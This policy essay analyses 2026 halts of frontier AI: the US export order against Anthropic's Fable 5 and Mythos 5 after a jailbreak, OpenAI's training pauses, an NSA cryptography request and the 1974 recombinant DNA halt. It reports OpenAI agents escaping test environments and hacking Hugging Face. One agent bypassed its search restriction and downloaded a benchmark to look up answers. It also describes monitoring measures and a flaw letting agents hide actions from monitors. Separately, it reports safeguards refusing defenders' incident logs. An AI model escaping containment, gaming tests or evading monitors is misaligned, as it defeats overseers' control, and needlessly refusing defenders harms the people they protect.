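Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, except US permanent residents, from both models. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, although its older models stayed available.

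Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why an order aimed at foreigners also stopped Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An address or a payment card shows roughly where someone is, but is weak evidence of their citizenship.

Checking each customer would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that many companies build models into their own software, which may pass on requests from foreign staff automatically. An American customer could therefore cause a violation without knowing it. If a share q of the people in a field are foreign nationals, the chance that a randomly chosen team of n people includes at least one is

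1 − (1 − q)^n

If each member had a one-in-five chance of being a foreign national, a team of ten would include at least one about 89% of the time. A research group that shared an account or automated assistant would usually have had to exclude some members or stop using the model.

### What the government feared

Officials acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

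*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

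Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the danger was serious. According to the company, the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models, three less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

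If these results are right, the order prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the outcome. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, thought Amazon's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

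The government still had some reason to worry. A broader jailbreak of Fable 5 could have exposed the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works across a wide range of tasks. Ojha's *The AI Kill Switch* discusses a report in The Economist that Mythos had compromised "almost all" of a classified environment within hours, according to a senator who had heard it from the head of the NSA. Ojha thinks this was probably a controlled test, and it isn't clear that the incident influenced the order.

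But the fear of future jailbreaks applies to every capable model with safeguards. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The order is therefore hard to explain as a general safety rule, whatever officials believed about Fable 5.

### How the models came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access to the model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day.

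Before the controls ended, Anthropic modified its system by training a new classifier, a smaller AI that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead.

False alarms can outnumber real attacks even when a classifier is accurate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The order therefore continued to hinder programmers after access returned.

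The letter could also have delayed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the model itself might bar some of the researchers needed to fix its safeguards. An order meant to make a system safer should at least let its developers keep working on it, under supervision if necessary.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with technical staff and computing power for testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could discover the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. Such a scale would give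 officials a basis for deciding when to intervene, although companies would be partly writing the standard for their own products.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said officials had asked for a limited launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

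OpenAI had agreed to the delay, which was short, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and would expect similar treatment if it refused. According to Sacks, the government restricted Anthropic's models after the company turned down a request, which would certainly encourage other companies to treat requests as orders.

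Others besides the administration's opponents held this view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary order had in practice created an involuntary approval process, citing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

Early in August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the executive order required, but declined to publish it. Participating developers may know more about the rules than the public does. Without a published test, a university or small company planning a powerful model cannot easily tell, before paying for training, whether the government will want to review the result.

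### Britain's testing institute

The restrictions also affected a body that looks for the dangers that worried the US government. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and it had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The institute had not received Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

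Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to the Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model because the companies were American. The restriction was not complete, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

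Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute would again test leading models before release. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (NDTV Profit) describes this as a reversal of the US policy. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that the institute was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long such access will last.

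Keeping a model from foreign testers may protect secrets, but it also removes an independent check. If two independent teams each have a 40% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, both will miss it 16% of the time. Real teams use similar methods, so both would miss it more often than that. A second team is still most useful when the first works for a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead.

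### Other costs

Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems, whom the government had meant to protect. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who warned that businesses cannot rely on a tool that someone could switch off.

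A laboratory could have moved its work to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, but changing models mid-experiment can make the earlier and later results impossible to compare. Such scientific losses are harder to count than lost sales because research groups do not have to report experiments they postponed or repeated.

The order may also have made the United States less attractive to foreign researchers. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American companies would return to China. He made this guess within hours of the order, but if he is right, the loss would outlast the shutdown.

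### Is using a model an export?

Export law normally controls goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Officials can also restrict a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreigner by someone in the United States. An American engineer may need a licence to show a foreign colleague the plans for a controlled machine, even if they work in the same office.

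The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter, which covered every foreign national, unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model.

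The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the word "release" as the main difficulty. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. One of the rules cited in the letter also concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, which makes it a strange basis for a ban that covered British and Canadian civilians.

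The department's best reply is that foreign developers can use their access for distillation, which can transfer some of a model's ability even while the weights stay in the United States. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models this way. But the export rules are more lenient with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the US a finished program in machine-readable form does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer may be able to reconstruct the source code from it.

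Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer that taught someone to build a cyber weapon might qualify, but a recipe or a chemistry lesson would not. To defend a ban on all use under this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

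In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein thinks this suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such use. Legion Legaltech, which challenged the order in court on 23 June, argued that existing law does not cover it. Rozenshtein still finds the government's authority plausible, particularly over the weights, so the order was legally doubtful but not plainly unlawful.

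### What the constitution would allow

A law written for AI could avoid the argument about exports, but it would have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined licensing AI models and classifying AI research as secret. Scher also helped write the draft treaty on superintelligence. Both authors consider the two policies sound, so they had no reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

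They expect courts to treat a model's weights differently from the algorithms that train it, because engineers write algorithms for one another to read, discuss and improve, while weights instruct a machine and no person can read them as an argument. In the 1990s, a court protected the source code of an encryption program because its author, an academic, had used it to communicate ideas. The Supreme Court has never settled how far this protection extends or whether it covers text that a model produces.

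If the First Amendment protects models, a licence would be an administrative prior restraint, a procedure that can stop speech before it happens. Courts allow such restraints if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can appeal to a judge, and the government has to justify a refusal. The unpublished August framework would probably fail this test if it became a compulsory licence, because nobody outside the framework can check its standards.

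Courts would also look at what a safety test measured, because they are more willing to accept rules that apply regardless of the subject of speech, such as a limit on when someone may broadcast. A test of whether a model can break into a computer mainly concerns the model's actions, but a test of whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon concerns the content of its text. To require the second kind of test, the government would have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly written. Mark and Scher think the government could do this. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

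Classifying research would be much harder to defend. An order against publishing a scientific idea is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Judges in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher found no comparable evidence of what AI could do in 2025.

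The draft treaty on superintelligence would require countries to stop people from publishing prohibited research on better training methods. An American researcher could challenge that rule in court and would probably have a good chance of winning unless the government could connect the particular paper to an immediate catastrophe. Limits on large training runs would be easier to defend because they restrict computer use more than speech.

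Congress would also have to act. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authority from Congress before deciding questions of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher are certain that licensing AI is such a question. They consider older laws a poor substitute. The Defense Production Act, for instance, is meant to help the government secure scarce materials, not to restrict software that anyone can copy. The Sanders-Casar bill would provide the authority if Congress passed it.

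Even with a new law, writing detailed rules could take longer than the life of a model. A major rule may need up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 84 days. Congress could exempt an AI agency from some of these steps, and existing exceptions for emergencies and military matters might also help. But faster rules would give the public less chance to find mistakes.

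### An emergency power or an unwritten licence

Anthropic and its critics in government agree on more than their dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. The company objected that the June order did not follow a transparent process set out in law.

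A government needs to be able to act quickly if a model is helping people attack hospitals or power stations. Eight months of rulemaking would be far too slow, and officials may have to keep some evidence secret to avoid teaching others the attack. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

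But speed and secrecy also make it easy to punish an opponent. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the June letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. This does not prove that officials acted out of revenge, but without published criteria, Anthropic could not show that they had treated it differently from its competitors.

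Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. This is a fair point about publicity, but it would be a bad basis for regulation. If warnings about a model's dangers make the government more likely to ban it, developers will have a reason to keep quiet about what they find.

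The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Under the draft treaty, the Director-General's emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council confirms them, which is a useful example of a time limit. A similar rule would have allowed the June order while officials studied Amazon's report, then required them to justify any extension. It would work only if officials could not simply reissue the same order.

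### What happens to the sample trials

| Trial | If the government bars foreigners from a hosted model | If it reviews new models before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hospital fine-tunes a small model | Its own model keeps working | Very unlikely to be affected |
| 2. Safety laboratory implants a flaw | Training can continue, but a hosted auditing tool may stop | Very unlikely to be affected |
| 3. University trains a model on chemistry | Training can continue | Unlikely to be affected, since the tests measure hacking |
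| 4. Company trains its frontier model further | Foreign staff cannot use the restricted model | Release may have to wait for the government |

A restriction would affect the hospital and the university mainly if they used the hosted model as an assistant, for example to write their training code. The safety laboratory is more exposed. If it were using a model like Fable 5 to search for the flaws it had implanted, an order like the June letter would stop the search halfway. The laboratory could finish with another model, but it could not tell whether a change in the detection rate came from the flaws or from the new model.

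For the company in trial 4, the training run would remain legal, however large, but after paying for it the company might have to wait for permission to sell the model. It would also need to know whether its foreign engineers could keep working on the model, because losing them mid-run could waste much of the computation.

The restrictions do not affect the first three trials because the researchers can run open-weight models on their own computers. Reddie notes that such models have so far avoided export restrictions, since nobody can contain them once they are public. The export rules also exempt widely distributed software. This protection applies only once the weights are published. Unpublished weights are the clearest target for export controls, so the government could try to stop a company from releasing them.

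Controls on hosted models may push users towards models that are harder to supervise. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios that the fear of a sudden shutdown gives open models a big advantage. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find or develop alternatives. Anthropic could respond to Amazon's report by adding a classifier for every user of Fable 5 at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

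## Halts inside AI companies

AI companies can also stop their own work without a law or an order. OpenAI did this twice in 2026, after its AI agents got out of environments meant to contain them. A company can act faster than a legislature, and it can end a halt as soon as it has fixed the problem. But it is judging its own work, and its competitors may keep going during the halt.

### OpenAI's first pause

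In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a safer, more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining projects one by one.

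A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks. Once a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Staff had said at a security conference that week that they were slowing tests while they improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

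On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other projects. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its new, more secure environments first.

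Most projects could restart once they moved to an environment with better isolation and monitoring. For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended and responded to human oversight. Engineers can check whether a computer is cut off from the internet, but deciding how much evidence of good behaviour is enough requires judgement, and OpenAI did not specify a threshold.

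The announcement doesn't name the people who decided on the pause. Under the framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who decide whether training is safe enough to continue are therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify the total. It estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

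### The second pause

The improvements were not enough, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet through a gap in the filter that controls which web addresses a computer can look up. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web to identify a person from clues in a blog post, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to query other search engines with its own code. It also guessed that the question came from a published test, downloaded that test from the stored copy, and searched its questions for the answer.

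OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences to look for other gaps. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. At least some of the computation used on that model was therefore wasted.

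The September pause was broader than the August one because it also covered evaluations. Evaluations test whether a model can hack, deceives its users or tries to escape, and many require the model to use tools. During the pause, OpenAI could learn little more about how dangerous its best models were. A short stop was still reasonable, because the company had just found that its test environment leaked, and a hacking test in a leaky environment can turn into a real attack.

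The company still had to test the environment itself. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found several previously unknown flaws. One flaw, in a compression tool called Brotli that much web software uses, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers released a corrected version after OpenAI reported the flaw. A strict ban on tool use by capable AI agents would have forbidden this exercise and made it hard for OpenAI to meet its own condition for restarting.

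Training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet. The halt had lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article also describes a new control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the last step of an emergency stop, but people still need time to notice a problem and give the order.

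OpenAI itself decided that it had met its conditions. Outside reviewers can find flaws that a company has missed, as METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, did in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

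During the second pause, OpenAI also proposed a more permanent check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would work like a licensing regime inside the company. OpenAI concedes that such measures slow releases.

### What a pause costs in trial 4

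Either pause would have stopped the company in sample trial 4. Under the August rules it could still have done a practice run a hundredth of the size and evaluated the result, but in September it could have done neither with its most capable models.

Trial 4's 5 × 10^24 FLOP would keep 2,000 H100 chips busy for about four weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Leaving the chips idle for 11 days would waste about $1.1 million, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. A frontier company could easily afford that, and could lend the chips to other projects in the meantime. The delay is more serious, because the run would take about 40% longer and a competitor might release its model first.

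Monitoring adds a smaller but permanent burden. In reinforcement learning, writing the answers takes about a fifth of the operations, or 10^24 FLOP in trial 4. Monitoring at 20% of that would take another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice as much as the chemistry group's whole training run in trial 3. This would add only 4% to the operations in trial 4, but more to the time, because chips are less efficient at writing answers than at training.

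A pause at OpenAI would not affect the first three trials, because they can use open-weight models. But if OpenAI researchers had been implanting a flaw in one of the company's most capable models, as in trial 2, the September pause would have stopped them too.

### The defenders whom the safeguards refused

The July attack also showed how a company's limits on its models can obstruct people trying to prevent harm. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and wanted an AI model to work out what the attacker had done. The attack involved "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026).

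*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the security team first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. This also meant that no stolen passwords or other attack data left the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

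The refusals are hard to avoid if a safeguard checks only the text of a request, because a log that gives an investigator evidence also gives an attacker instructions. To tell the two apart, AI companies could check security teams' identities in advance and give them a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did for its partners with Mythos 5. A team that applies for access only after an attack begins may get it too late. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers.

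David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued more broadly that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He added that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. His argument is strong where the freely available model is just as good, but where the American model is much better at attacking computers, a refusal still denies criminals help they can't get elsewhere.

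### A request to stop cryptography research

A few months later, the US government was worried about the AI companies' own research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

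In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted such work limited to small, defined teams that coordinated closely with it. A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

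No law required the companies to agree, but a company might reasonably hesitate to refuse a request from the NSA. The agency's director decides which models fall under the government's release framework, and VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that did not announce a pause. They wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI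 find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that the statement appeared to confirm that the companies' tests were continuing. VandeHei wrote a day later that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but recovering them from the product can take longer than anyone can wait. A weakness is a faster way to solve such a problem. Anyone who learns it can use it to read other people's messages, and defenders need to know it too so they can decide which systems to replace first. Replacing them is slow because the encryption method may be built into browsers, bank systems and chips all over the world.

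Ideally, researchers find a weakness in a cryptographic method before anyone depends on it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI had become good at this work at the best possible time, because the world is already replacing its older cryptography and choosing among new methods.

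The December discovery is harder to handle because it concerns cryptography that people already rely on. Suppose defenders need two years after a warning to replace a weak method, and a hostile government would discover the weakness on its own in three years. The table shows how long systems would be exposed.

| Choice | If nobody steals the research | If thieves steal each result at once |
|---|---|---|
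| Research now and warn defenders | 0 years | 2 years |
| Pause for two years, then research and warn | 1 year | 2 years |
| Warn now on the basis of a finding kept secret, and pause further work on it | 0 years | 0 years, if the first finding stays safe |

A pause before anyone has found the weakness only delays the warning. Once the warning is out, turning the weakness into a complete attack may help thieves more than defenders, who already know what to replace. The NSA's request is therefore easier to justify for this weakness than for cryptography research in general. If the companies also stopped testing the replacement methods, everyone might move to a new system with an undiscovered flaw.

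*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) draws a similar line between disclosure and research. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, supports close coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully so that defenders have time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became trustworthy because experts spent decades trying to break it in public, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

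The best argument for a halt is the risk of theft, because a stolen result could give a hostile government a method of attack years before it would have found one itself. But this is a stronger reason for better security and small teams than for stopping the research, since companies that stop could miss a weakness that the same government finds first.

The companies' new safeguards could also create the problem that Hugging Face had. An independent cryptographer who asks a commercial model to attack a widely used method may get a refusal, even if the aim is to warn the method's users. More of this research would then happen inside the few companies that have unrestricted models, where outsiders can't check it.

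### Can one company slow down alone?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter arguing that no company can slow down alone. A company that pauses while its competitors continue loses customers and staff, and the public gains little because someone else builds the dangerous model anyway.

Suppose two rival companies are each deciding whether to pause. A company that pauses directly loses 1 unit but makes the world safer, which is worth 2 units to each company. If only one pauses, it also loses business worth 5 units to the other. The table shows the result for the company that is choosing.

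| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | −4 |
| Company continues | 7 | 0 |

Each company gains by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get 0, although each would get 3 if both paused. An enforceable agreement between them would solve the problem. The draft treaty on superintelligence is meant to establish such an agreement between governments.

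The events of August partly fit this pattern. OpenAI slowed down, but Anthropic said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that neither company was stopping altogether.

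But OpenAI paused alone twice, so the letter's claim is too strong for short halts. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers can face lawsuits and lose customers. In the example, the company would pause even while its rival continued if pausing spared it more than 4 units of such damage. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a seventh of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues think the US has over the nearest Chinese company. A year-long pause would be much harder to justify to shareholders, especially if it mainly protected people outside the company.

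According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that pausing was a competitive disadvantage and proposed shared rules requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. If several companies applied the same rules, each would know what its rivals had to do before going further.

An agreement among AI companies to pause could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make deals that unreasonably restrict trade. A promise among rivals to delay their products looks much like a cartel's promise to limit supply, and good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. A company can lawfully pause on its own. The safest route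 to a joint pause would be a law that requires it, or a narrow exemption that covers safety tests and halts but forbids any discussion of prices.

Critics also suspect the large companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competition. Sacks accused the leading developers of closed models of trying to get the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. A joint slowdown would preserve the leading company's advantage, and many employees of AI companies own shares in their employers. But a slowdown would also delay the products that make those shares valuable, so the signatories could gain or lose money from one.

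OpenAI admits that frontier companies largely set their own rules on these risks, and it wants public rules that are proportionate and do not entrench established firms. Requiring safety cases would add a fixed cost, which would burden small groups most unless the rule covered only the most capable models. Under that limit, the hospital and the chemistry group would be exempt, and the company in trial 4 would bear the cost.

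## The 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments

In 1974, competing biologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments together, although no law required it. OpenAI's rivals, by contrast, kept working when it paused its training in 2026. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. When they put the joined DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides, so a laboratory can produce large amounts of a single gene.

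The usual carrier for the new gene is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. Bacteria can pass plasmids to one another, which was one reason for the halt.

### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from the monkey virus SV40 to bacterial DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object, and Berg then postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*. Fredrickson was director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during much of the later dispute.

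By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had shown that an enzyme could cut plasmids so that they were easy to join. Scientists at a conference that summer realised they would soon be able to combine DNA from almost any two sources. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy turned to Berg.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

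- making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

The eleven signatories, who included Boyer and Cohen, asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. They worried mainly that *E. coli* might carry a dangerous gene into people's intestines and pass it to bacteria that cause disease. They admitted that they had little data and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or even abandoned.

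The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The second condition made the halt easier to end, because researchers could work on containment without doing the deferred experiments. Berg and colleagues also asked for an international meeting early in 1975 and for an NIH committee to write guidelines, so from the beginning there was a plan for replacing the halt.

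Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama gave up plasmid experiments he had already started. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, was angry because the version printed in *Nature* omitted a word and seemed to ban research he had done for years. Johnson, a scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled that his organisation stopped work too. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but all of them observed the halt.

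### From a halt to graded containment

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt without imposing broad categories of restriction. Others thought the proposed rules were too weak. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter demanding that the halt continue until the public had a say, but the participants did not formally discuss it.

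Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, championed biological containment as a way to restart the work. This meant using bacteria, viruses and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to the physical containment laboratories already relied on, such as safety cabinets and restricted rooms. One group of participants worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer carrier on paper.

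The two kinds of containment multiply each other's effect. Suppose that one bacterium in 10,000 escapes from a laboratory, and that one in a million of those that escape survives. The chance that any given bacterium does both is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 10 billion

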